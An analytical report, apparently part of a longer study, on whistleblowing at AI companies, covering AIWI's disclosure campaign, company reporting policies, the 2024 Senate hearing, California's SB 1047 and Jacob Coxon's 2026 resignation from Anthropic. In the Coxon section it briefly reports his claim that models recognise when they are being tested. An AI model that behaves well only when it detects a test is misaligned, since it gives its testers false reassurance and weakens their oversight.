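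AIWI's *AI Companies*, the open call behind the campaign, ranks companies by how much they disclose. At Level 0, a company discloses little more than the existence of a whistleblowing policy. At Level 1, it publishes the policy, including who may use it, how investigations work and whether employees can enforce its promises. At Level 2, it also publishes evidence of how the system performs, such as the number of reports, the share made anonymously and the proportion of whistleblowers who later left. AIWI asks companies to reach at least Level 1. The ranking measures only openness, so a company could reach Level 1 with a bad policy.

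AIWI argues that companies lose nothing by publishing their whistleblowing policies, since these describe procedures and contain no trade secrets. It also reports from interviews that many insiders do not know or understand their employer's system. One anonymous respondent expected that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Such answers show that the fear exists, but not how common it is. To persuade companies that internal reporting is in their interest, AIWI cites a 2020 study at George Washington University of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US firms. Firms with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. Good management may partly explain the correlation, since it could lead to both more reports and fewer legal problems.

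A published policy can also give employees false confidence. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) cites a statistic that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported internally. This does not prove that internal channels are dangerous, because about three-quarters of the people who received SEC awards had also started internally, so most retaliation would fall on internal reporters even if their choice carried no extra risk. AIWI also warns that the Dodd-Frank Act's protection against retaliation does not cover someone who reports only inside the company.

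The campaign had modest results after five months. Anthropic published a partial policy in December 2025, but four of the six companies still had no public policy. Neither Meta nor Google's parent, Alphabet, answered Transformer's questions about whether they would publish a policy. Koch told Transformer that one AI company had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign, but he declined to name it because he still hoped to work with it.

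### What each company adopted

OpenAI has made the most extensive written commitments, but it made two of the main changes before the letter appeared. It opened its anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, in April 2024 and dropped the non-disparagement terms in May. In October, three months after news of the SEC complaint, it released its first public policy on raising concerns, a three-page document (OpenAI, 2024).

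OpenAI's revised 13-page policy of 12 January 2026 treats "AI Safety Concerns" as a separate category. An employee needs only a good-faith concern that a model, product or service could harm customers, other people or society. She does not have to allege that anyone broke a law, so inside the company the policy closes the gap the signatories described. She can report the concern to the Compliance team or anonymously through the hotline. Compliance can then pass it to senior leadership, an internal safety group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

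This review is meant to find out whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. OpenAI does not treat it as a formal investigation. It may do little to help an employee who thinks that well-informed executives have made a reckless decision. OpenAI promises to acknowledge reports within two business days and give an update within 30 days, but these deadlines appear in the policy's section on misconduct. For safety concerns, it promises only to follow up and to tell the employee when the review has ended.

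OpenAI has met most of the letter's first principle and part of its second. Staff may report to regulators or to Congress without telling the company first. However, OpenAI's policy provides no route to an independent organisation, and anonymous reports reach the board only if Compliance or others at the company forward them. OpenAI says it cannot see the data that would identify an anonymous reporter, but the policy gives employees no way to verify this. Outside its European appendix, the policy does not list former employees among the people it covers, although three of the signatories' four principles name them. The policy also directly conflicts with the fourth principle, because it treats unauthorised disclosure of confidential information, "including media leaks", as misconduct that can be reported through the same hotline as concerns about unsafe models.

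AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls OpenAI's revised policy the most comprehensive of any frontier AI company. AIWI's preliminary review found that OpenAI had wholly or partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. The policy still lacked an appeals process, data on how the system performs and binding language that would let employees enforce the promise of no retaliation. OpenAI said it was already revising the policy when AIWI's comments arrived, so AIWI can claim only some of the credit. California's new AI law, which the policy cites, gave the company another reason to revise it.

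According to AIWI, Anthropic removed non-disparagement terms from its standard agreements after the publicity of May 2024 and said it would not enforce existing ones against employees who raised safety concerns. The whistleblowing policy it published in December 2025 covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. Employees can report anonymously through an outside provider, NAVEX. Reports go to the executive in charge of the scaling policy (Jared Kaplan at the time), or to Anthropic's president if they concern that executive. By July 2026 Anthropic also listed an emergency system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum for safety suggestions.

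Because this channel covers breaches of the scaling policy, its reach depends on what that policy promises. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) criticises it for retreating from earlier commitments to pause. When a company withdraws a commitment, its employees can no longer report a breach of it. Anthropic went further than OpenAI in one respect by promising to monitor and review how its reporting system works, though it did not promise to publish the results. AIWI credits Anthropic with acting without scandal or regulatory pressure, but this is only partly convincing because California had enacted its law less than three months earlier, and Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with it that same month.

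Neither Google DeepMind nor Meta had published a whistleblowing policy by late January 2026, according to AIWI. Both parent companies have public codes of conduct, but AIWI counts these as fragments of a policy at most. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that also surveys the companies directly, judged Meta's policy reasonable in July 2026 but said Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. Transformer describes the best-known dispute of this kind, in which Meta used an arbitration clause to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, from promoting her critical book *Careless People*. She did not work on AI, but Meta's AI staff could reasonably draw conclusions from the case about how the company treats critics.

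In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, three of the four indicators under governance and accountability concern whistleblowing. Seven reviewers set the grades, including Stuart Russell, who had endorsed the letter. In that category, Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai each received an F. In an earlier survey by the institute (Future of Life Institute, 2025), xAI said it had a whistleblowing policy but kept it private because it applied only to xAI employees. Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, declined to answer, and a year later the institute still found no clear whistleblowing channel there.

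## Former employees before legislators in 2024: the US Senate and California's SB 1047

The "Right to Warn" signatories put their requests to the companies, which were free to ignore them. Within three months, two of the signatories, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, were asking legislators for binding rules. In August 2024 they wrote to California's leaders in support of SB 1047, an AI safety bill. On 17 September Saunders testified before a US Senate subcommittee.

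The Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law had by then become the main venue for AI hearings in Congress. This was its sixth hearing on AI in that Congress, according to *Blumenthal & Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, from the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal. Rachel Leach's study of the series, *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026), found that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, made a similar point at the hearing. He said that executives with a financial interest in AI had made rosy promises in earlier testimony, and that this hearing would start to test them.

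The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) lists four witnesses: Saunders, Helen Toner, Margaret Mitchell and David Evan Harris. Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the hearing, told them that all four had left AI companies over concerns about safety, which oversimplified two of the departures. Google had dismissed Mitchell in 2021, and Toner had left OpenAI's board after it tried and failed to remove Sam Altman. Toner had also been a director, not an employee, so her knowledge of OpenAI came from serving on its board.

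### Saunders on security

Saunders had worked at OpenAI for three years, on the Alignment team and then on Superalignment. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he said that OpenAI publicly claimed to take security seriously but had not made it a priority. His most serious factual claim was that, for "long periods of time", vulnerabilities would have allowed him or hundreds of other engineers to "bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced AI systems including GPT-4".

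When he read the statement aloud, he said "employees" instead of "engineers", according to the lightly edited *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024) published the next day by the website Tech Policy Press. The spoken version describes a more serious problem, since many engineers need some access to the models to do their jobs and most other staff do not.

Saunders did not claim that anyone had stolen a model, or say what the vulnerabilities were, when they existed, how he knew about them or whether OpenAI had since fixed them. He had reasons to be vague, because details could help a thief and breach his duty of confidentiality. Someone with the power to obtain OpenAI's access records and security reports from those years could still check his claim, since they should show who could reach the model weights.

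His statement that OpenAI did not prioritise security is a judgement, and he gave a reason for it later in the hearing. He said that OpenAI had an organisational goal called "maintaining research velocity" and that it was reluctant to adopt more secure systems if they made extra work for researchers or slowed them down.

He also connected security to competition with China, an issue that opponents of regulation usually raise. He told Blumenthal that if a foreign government stole an advanced system before anyone understood its dangers, the two countries would end up in a standoff, each afraid of what the other might do with it. His argument implies that a country can't keep a lead in AI without careful security, however fast its companies move.

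### Saunders on timing

Saunders told the senators that it was "plausible that an AGI system could be built in as little as three years", or by September 2027. He used the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". He said such systems could act on their own over long periods and do most jobs that people can do.

His evidence was o1, a model OpenAI had announced a few days earlier. As a teenager he had trained for years for an international computer science competition. He said OpenAI's systems had just gone from failing to qualify for it to winning a gold medal. According to OpenAI's announcement, however, the model reached the gold-medal score only when allowed 10,000 submissions per problem. With 50, it scored around the middle of the field.

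At the end of the hearing, Blumenthal asked the witnesses to predict when AI would be as smart as people. Saunders said he had put the chance of something "catastrophically dangerous" within about three years at 10% or more, and that many people inside OpenAI talked about similar things. He thought it would probably take longer, perhaps five or ten years, but he had not felt comfortable working for an organisation that didn't take the possibility seriously.

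These are separate forecasts. The earlier one concerns AGI and gives no probability. The 10% estimate concerns a catastrophically dangerous system, which would not have to be able to do most human jobs. Saunders also described the 10% estimate in the past tense, so the three-year period may have started before he resigned in February 2024.

If the event has not happened by the end of 2027, that will hardly count against his forecast, because he gave it only a 10% chance. His argument for regulation does not require a higher estimate, since a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe would justify preparation in most other industries.

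### Toner, Mitchell and Harris

Toner sat on OpenAI's nonprofit board from 2021 until November 2023, while she worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024) described a gap between what people inside AI companies expect and what policymakers think they expect. She wrote that people in Washington often treated AGI as science fiction or a marketing ploy, while people at the companies considered it an entirely serious goal. Many of those involved thought they could reach it in 10 or 20 years, and some thought it could take as little as one to three.

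Toner could vouch for what researchers forecast, but she gave no date of her own and said she did not know how long the country had to prepare. Her judgement came from her time in the boardroom, which had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". She also described companies that set a launch date and then did whatever safety work they could fit in before it, and asked readers to imagine planning rocket launches that way.

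Toner asked Congress for six things:

- transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, covering safety tests, internal uses and real-world incidents;
- public funding for research on measuring AI and making it safe;
- a system of independent audits, with a federal authority to license the auditors;
- stronger protection for whistleblowers at AI companies;
- more technical experts in government;
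- clear rules on who is liable when AI causes harm.

Mitchell had been a researcher at Microsoft before she joined Google in 2016 and founded its Ethical AI team. When she testified, she worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but she spoke in a personal capacity. She recounts in *Oversight of AI* (Mitchell, 2024) that in 2015 she showed an AI system a series of photographs of a huge explosion at an oil storage terminal. The blast had wounded dozens of people, and the system commented on how great it was. She traced the response to training data in which people mostly posted about happy things.

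Mitchell's main complaint was that developers seldom study how training data shapes what a model does. She compared them to cooks who do not know what their ingredients do. She also said that companies reward employees for launching products but do not promote them for preventing bad press. To work around this at Google, she and her colleagues invented "model cards", short documents on a model's intended uses and limits, which teams could launch like any other product. She asked for research grants, mandatory documentation and a government-supported body that technology workers could report to. As far as she could tell, existing whistleblower protections were "virtually meaningless", because a company can easily punish someone and give another reason for it.

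Harris worked at Facebook and its parent company, Meta, from 2018 to 2023, on teams responsible for elections and for ethical AI. He told the senators that neither team still existed. He argued that voluntary self-regulation fails because less responsible rivals offer whatever a careful company gives up. When Facebook cut back on viral videos in 2018, TikTok offered them instead, and by 2024 Facebook was promoting much the same videos to win users back. He wanted liability for AI companies, licences for high-risk developers and marks that identify AI-generated content. He had also watched lobbyists in Sacramento persuade California legislators to change "shall" to "may" in bills at the last moment.

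| Witness | Observation | Judgement | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders | Vulnerabilities would have let hundreds of staff steal GPT-4. | OpenAI put speed of release ahead of rigorous testing. | AGI is plausible within three years, and OpenAI may miss dangerous capabilities in future models. |
| Toner | Many insiders expect AGI in 10 to 20 years, and some in one to three. | Internal safeguards are fragile when money is at stake. | She gave no date. |
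| Mitchell | Google's incentives favoured launches over foresight. | Companies exclude their ethics staff from critical decisions. | Proper study of training data would make models' behaviour more predictable. |
| Harris | Meta no longer has the two safety teams he worked on. | Voluntary self-regulation does not work. | Live audio deepfakes will reach millions of people at once. |

The witnesses disagreed about AGI. Mitchell said she did not know what human-level intelligence would mean for an AI system and thought pursuing it might be a mistake. Harris, a sociologist by training, had struggled with what to think of researchers who feared human extinction, but he noticed that they wanted much the same laws as he did. Someone who doubts Saunders's timeline can therefore still have reason to support those laws.

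### What questions added

All four witnesses testified under oath, so they risked prosecution if they knowingly lied, and they had to answer follow-up questions in public. Saunders attached the "Right to Warn" letter to his written statement. The letter's 13 signatories had agreed on a general argument about contracts and law. In his own testimony, Saunders could add what he had seen at OpenAI, and a senator could ask him to explain it.

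Blumenthal drew out the most useful testimony when he asked Toner what she had meant by fragile guardrails. She described two incidents. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board, but Microsoft released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without the board's approval. OpenAI had also launched GPT-4o the day before a Google event, and people inside the company had raised concerns that OpenAI could not fully carry out its safety commitments before the launch. The second incident happened after Toner left, so she knew of it only from the outside, and she kept to facts already in public reports because of her confidentiality obligations. Even so, she had supported her general judgement with details that others could investigate.

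Questions also drew out answers that helped OpenAI, which few people drafting an open letter would volunteer. Hawley read Toner Altman's earlier testimony that OpenAI tests extensively and consults outside experts before releasing any new system, and asked whether this was accurate. Toner said one could accurately describe the company's activities that way, but she worried about how much testing was enough and who decided. Hawley then asked whether OpenAI was doing enough to protect the public. She said it depended on how fast the company's research progressed, and that she had serious concerns only if its most aggressive predictions were right.

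The witnesses also challenged one another. Harris pointed out that Hugging Face, Mitchell's employer, still hosted copies of an image generator that researchers had linked to training data containing images of child sexual abuse. Mitchell said she had not known this and wanted to follow up.

Saunders's claim that staff could have stolen GPT-4 was his easiest to check, but no senator asked when this was possible, whether he had told his managers, or whether the weakness still existed. Senators had five minutes each in the opening round, several were hurrying between hearings and a vote, and no one from OpenAI was there to reply. The questions were mostly friendly, and senators used many of them to promote their own bills. A closed session with OpenAI's security staff would have tested the claim far better, and Saunders might have spoken more freely there.

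### What SB 1047 would have required

During the Senate hearing, California's SB 1047, which would have met several of the witnesses' requests, was awaiting Governor Gavin Newsom's signature. The bill did not come up in the questioning. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, had introduced it in February 2024, and the legislature had passed an amended version at the end of August.

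The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations, along with some expensive modified versions of them. GPT-4, by outside estimates, fell below that line, so the bill looked mainly to future models. It defined "critical harm" as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, from causes such as a biological weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. A developer of a covered model would have had to:

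- protect it against theft and misuse, and be able to shut it down completely;
- write, publish and follow a safety and security protocol;
- test whether the model could cause or materially help to cause critical harm, and hold it back if the risk was unreasonable;
- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026;
- report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

The attorney general could sue developers who broke these rules. After amendments in August, the largest penalties applied only where a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

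SB 1047 would also have protected employees who warned the attorney general or the state's labor commissioner that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the company had broken no law. Three weeks after the legislature approved that wording, Saunders asked the US Senate for the same protection. Developers would also have had to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. The bill would have written into law part of what the "Right to Warn" signatories had asked companies to accept voluntarily, although it would have protected reports to officials and not disclosures to the press.

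### The companies and their employees

OpenAI came out against the bill on 21 August. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener that the federal government should set rules for frontier models because the issues touched national security. He argued that a separate California law would slow innovation and could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Google and Meta also opposed it. Meta argued that developers would stop releasing open models if they could be held liable for what others later did with them.

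The industry was divided. In July, Anthropic had asked for amendments, above all to limit penalties imposed before any harm had occurred. After the bill was amended in August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that he was not certain. Elon Musk, who owns the OpenAI rival xAI, supported the bill.

Saunders and Kokotajlo answered OpenAI within days. They wrote that they had joined the company to help make powerful AI safe and had resigned because they no longer trusted it to develop its systems safely, honestly and responsibly, so its lobbying did not surprise them. They pointed out that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but now opposed an actual bill. They saw little sign that Congress would act if the matter were left to it, and said a federal law could override California's if one passed. OpenAI replied that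 they had mischaracterised its position.

Anyone could check their letter's charge about Altman by comparing his testimony with Kwon's letter, although Kwon could answer that a company can consistently want federal rules and oppose state ones. For the loss of trust, readers had to rely on the judgement of two people with direct experience of the company, and Kokotajlo had been ready to give up his equity to be free to express that judgement.

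On 9 September more than 100 current and former employees of frontier developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, urged Newsom to sign the bill. Writing in a personal capacity, they warned that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, such as wider access to biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also said that companies could feasibly test for these risks and put reasonable safeguards in place.

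The letter's last point, that companies could run the tests, was its most useful contribution. The risk of attacks was a forecast that Newsom had already heard from others. People who build and test models are well placed to judge whether a company can run the tests, and their answer contradicted the objection that the science was too immature for legal duties. The larger number of signatures also mattered. Only thirteen people had signed the June letter, so a sceptic could call them a disgruntled few. Some of the September signatories still worked for companies that were lobbying against the bill. However, the signatories were still a small minority of the industry's staff, and nobody could question them about which tests they had in mind.

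### The veto

Newsom hinted at his decision on the day of the Senate hearing. At a technology conference in San Francisco, he asked which risks from AI were demonstrable and which were hypothetical, said he could not solve for everything, and worried that the bill might have a chilling effect. The same day he signed two bills against election deepfakes. Harris had helped write them and had just told the senators that they were awaiting signature. Unlike the catastrophes that SB 1047 addressed, deepfakes were something voters had already seen.

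Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In his veto message he objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so, and that a law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a company used a model in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions, and that it applied strict standards even to basic functions of a large system. He wanted rules that were based on evidence about how AI systems behave and that could adapt as the technology changed.

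Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and said that a state-only approach might be justified if Congress did nothing. He objected that the bill covered only large models, but a bill that also covered small ones would have reached far more companies and met even stronger opposition from those who said it would stifle innovation. Still, he was right that a model's cost is only a rough guide to its danger. The employees did little to answer this point in their letters, because they argued that the danger was real and the tests were feasible, not that $100 million was the right threshold.

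Newsom asked a group of experts to propose a better approach, and they wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Wiener introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047.

### What legislators repeated

Toner had written that many insiders thought AGI could be achieved within 10 or 20 years, and that some thought it could take as little as one to three. In his opening remarks, before the witnesses spoke, Blumenthal mentioned the longer range and then said that one to three years was "the latest prediction, in fact, before this committee". He did not mention that Toner had attributed the shorter estimate only to some insiders.

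Blumenthal was more accurate about whistleblower law. After Toner repeated the "Right to Warn" signatories' point that existing statutes may not cover warnings about lawful but dangerous practices, he restated it for the record, using the example of a company that fails to build safety features into a product.

A central aim of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (AIWPA), which Senator Charles Grassley introduced in May 2025, is to close the same gap. Its sponsors included Hawley, Amy Klobuchar and Marsha Blackburn, all of whom had questioned the witnesses. The bill would protect reports of serious dangers to public safety as well as illegal conduct. It would also protect anyone who reports a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, which closely matches what Saunders described. He may not have inspired the wording, since Grassley had taken up OpenAI's exit agreements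 before the hearing and many others had warned about theft.

A commentary in TIME quoted Saunders's security claim to argue that the government should require companies to protect their models. It treated his account as established, although nobody had yet asked OpenAI for the records that could confirm it.

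## The 2026 staff letter "Pacing the Frontier" and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

The insiders who drew the most attention in 2026 mostly spoke in broader terms than William Saunders, who had made at least one claim to the Senate that anyone with OpenAI's records could check.

In February Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, announced his resignation in a footnoted letter on X and said he planned to study poetry, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost*. He wrote that "the world is in peril" from a series of connected crises, of which AI was only one. The partisan newsletter armageddonprose took him to mean that Anthropic put competition ahead of safety, in *Anthropic 'Head of the Safeguards Research Team' Resigns, Cites Existential Threat*. Sharma himself was vaguer, writing that he had seen how hard it was to act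 on one's values under constant pressure "to set aside what matters most".

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who left OpenAI the same month, had a more concrete objection. In a New York Times essay, she opposed the company's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT, because users had confided so much in it that advertisers could manipulate them. Anyone could see the advertisements, so her readers had to take much less on trust than Sharma's did.

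### The letter of July 2026

On 28 July, employees of nearly a dozen AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, with AI systems doing much of the work of designing their successors. Capabilities might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. No company or country wants to slow down alone, and nobody yet has a way to slow everyone at once. The signatories therefore asked the US government to "support an international effort" to develop the technical tools and forms of governance that would let the world "deliberately pace" automated AI research.

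The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. But Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported for CNN that staff had urged the government to slow the pace of development. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said that "they don't want a pause" but do want the option of one (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Nolan adds that the companies want neutral, government-backed guidance that could verify a slowdown and hold every developer to the same rules.

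The letter's careful wording probably explains much of its support. As thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, people could sign even if they thought a slowdown was premature, and without endorsing any particular account of the danger. Some went further in personal comments on the letter's website. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and called on companies to slow it down together.

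The site listed 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the blogger Willison saw 1,324 at the start of August. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, several of his co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who had led OpenAI's Superalignment team until May 2024 and had since moved to other companies, also signed. Two years earlier, no current OpenAI employee had signed the "Right to Warn" letter by name.

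The signatories were still a small part of the workforce. The AI researcher Andrew Trask estimated their share on the evening of 28 July by counting names on the website and taking staff numbers from LinkedIn. thezvi reproduced his figures:

| Company | Signatories | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
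| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4% |

Both counts are rough. The staff totals presumably include salespeople, lawyers and others who don't build models, so the share among researchers is probably higher. Half of the names in Trask's count came from Anthropic, which has about a fifth of the companies' combined staff, so the letter is less representative of the industry than the list of companies suggests.

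Anthropic said it supported the petition and that its own research pointed to the same need. OpenAI was more guarded, saying that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would have to pace it, and that the company hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Google replied with a general sentence about developing AI safely, according to Metz and Ghaffary in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, and Meta declined to comment.

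### A warning the employer shares

Kokotajlo's warning in 2024 carried weight partly because he was ready to lose most of his family's wealth to give it. The signatories of the July 2026 letter took no comparable risk. A researcher at Anthropic who signed was doing what her chief executive had done. Outsiders can learn from her signature what she thinks, or at least what she is willing to be seen to think, but little about how strongly she thinks it.

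The number of signatures is weaker evidence about how soon AI will automate research than it seems. The signers work together, see the same internal results and read one another's posts, so their signatures do not amount to a thousand independent forecasts. If they are all wrong about the timing, they are probably wrong for the same reasons.

The companies also had something to gain, because tools that pace the whole industry would restrict their rivals too. Asking for such tools places no burden on a company until somebody builds them.

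Even so, the endorsements were useful to campaigners. The companies' own chief scientists are hard to dismiss as a disgruntled few. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and by then chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that the statement "helps establish common knowledge". Companies may already have suspected that their rivals were worried, but now they all knew it and knew that the others did too, which makes an agreement easier to propose. The companies had also reached the second of Keck and Sikkink's stages by taking a public position that critics could quote back to them.

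The letter is therefore good evidence that senior people at the companies think a slowdown may become necessary, but it is no evidence that they are acting as that belief requires. Six weeks later, a junior colleague accused them of failing to do so.

### Coxon's three years in the industry

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text, images and code before training for particular tasks. He joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in May 2026 because he believed it was more open about safety, according to Mint, which draws on the Wall Street Journal's reporting. He stayed at Anthropic for four months, so most of what he knew came from OpenAI. He could see from his job how fast models improve, but he probably knew less about how the companies test and guard them.

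Coxon says he took his concerns to his bosses at Anthropic and considered a new role in safety research. He decided against it because "even working on safety at Anthropic felt like being complicit in the race". Before he resigned he met Kokotajlo, who by then ran a research group called the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo told him that leaving was the right decision.

He also gave up money. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Anthropic employees must stay for six months before any of their equity vests, and that Coxon left two months short of that. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". This argument does not apply to OpenAI, where he kept his equity, but he accused OpenAI of recklessness and wanted to slow its work, which would be unlikely to raise its share price. Coxon gave up less than Kokotajlo had been prepared to, because Kokotajlo's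 equity had already vested.

### What he saw and what he expected

On the evening of 8 September, Coxon announced his resignation in seven posts on X. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He used "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than people.

In his best-known sentence, Coxon wrote that the people who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He was describing his colleagues' beliefs, but many readers took the sentence as his own prediction that AI would kill everyone by 2030. He added that many executives and senior researchers choose milder words for the press and express fear in private. A colleague who replied to him put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10%. Truthout's *Trump Claims the Only AI "Guardrail" Needed Is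 Himself* wrongly attributed that figure to Coxon, who had given no number.

Coxon's account of the two companies is partly observation and partly a guess at what other people were thinking. He wrote that many OpenAI staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic staff understood the stakes but thought nobody else would act responsibly, so they felt they had to get there first. His four months at Anthropic are weak evidence for a description of a company with thousands of employees, although some of those employees soon confirmed parts of it.

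The next day, Coxon told Axios that models now recognise when someone is testing them, calling this "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test falsely reassures its testers. This is his most checkable technical claim, because other researchers can look for signs of such recognition in a model's written reasoning.

In the same interview he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". When he charged Anthropic with acting irresponsibly, he was therefore objecting to it joining the race at all. He reported no skipped test and no breach of the company's scaling policy, so his complaint fell outside Anthropic's published whistleblowing policy.

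His forecasts went far beyond anything he had seen. He expected superhuman systems to arrive soon, able to "hack anything" and acquire real power and resources. He thought the world was not on track to prevent a global race, and that preventing one might take a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He was more hopeful about agreements between American companies. He closed by urging researchers still in the industry to call for different conditions.

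### His colleagues agree

The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems pursue what their developers intend), replied that Coxon was correct. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* quotes him as writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and that he put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Two other Anthropic safety researchers backed Coxon's account. Joe Benton called it "broadly accurate". Samuel Marks said that more senior people in the field usually voice greater concern, according to Computertrends' *Výzkumník opustil Anthropic i celý obor AI* (2026).

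These replies confirm what Coxon had observed. Outsiders no longer had to trust a man who had just quit, because people who still worked at Anthropic described their beliefs under their own names. The replies give much less support to the forecast. Hubinger's 10% is a personal estimate of an event without precedent, and The Next Web notes that many serious researchers put the risk far lower or at effectively zero. His time limit also differs from Coxon's, since a decade from September 2026 ends in 2036, about six years after "the end of the decade." As Computertrends reports, Hubinger considered the risk from current models low and was worried about future systems that improve themselves.

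Hubinger's second remark matters more than his number. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to get one. He runs this work, so he knows better than almost anyone whether such a plan exists, and the statement is unflattering to his employer. It is also more specific than anything in Coxon's posts, and an outside expert could check it by asking to see Anthropic's research plans.

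### The company, the sceptics and the president

Anthropic first responded as a company on 10 September. A spokesperson said it would keep testing its models aggressively for dangerous capabilities and was interested in working with the industry on the pace of releases, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. Coxon had not accused Anthropic of failing to test its models, so the statement about testing missed his point, but the company partly conceded it by expressing interest in working on the pace of releases.

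Amodei went further and said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". The software blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, observed that Amodei then published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building, and concluded that the two men had never disagreed about the facts. That is mostly right, since both think that AI could be catastrophic and that competition increases the danger. Amodei thinks a careful company should stay at the front and press for coordination from there, but Coxon thinks that companies in Anthropic's position make the race harder to stop. An insider's knowledge cannot settle this disagreement, because the answer depends on what rivals and governments would do if Anthropic held back.

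Some journalists were weary of such warnings. On 10 September a reporter for Fortune (2026) called Coxon's thread another doomsday post that leaves the public anxious and unsure what to do next. Coxon also described no specific wrongdoing in the posts and offered little that outsiders could check, which weakens them. He is clearly an insider, but much of the press called him a "whistleblower", a word that fits him only loosely. Heads of AI companies had publicly warned of extinction for years, so his reports of private fear were new at most in their bluntness.

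Others doubted the forecast. The writer Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, remembered hearing in 2023 of a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. Insiders can be sincere but wrong about timing. Computertrends describes another common objection, that companies play up the danger to stand out from competitors or to shape regulation in their favour. Coxon had anticipated this, writing that the fear was "not a marketing stunt". The equity he gave up is evidence of his own motives, but not of the executives'.

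President Donald Trump attacked the idea of restraint. On 14 September he wrote on Truth Social that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China, and told "Traitors, and Leakers" to beware, as Common Dreams' *'Madness and Puerility'* reports. He belittled Amodei, according to *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed* (Chitwood, 2026). Coxon had leaked nothing, but an employee with a secret to report could reasonably have thought the warning applied to her.

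By then Coxon was also becoming a campaigner. Common Dreams reported that he was about to join Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent on the left, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, at the "Pro-Human Assembly". Their political differences made it hard to call him partisan. Still, appearing at political events gives opponents a reason to treat a witness as an advocate, though it doesn't change what he saw while working at the companies.

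### Why this post and not the earlier ones

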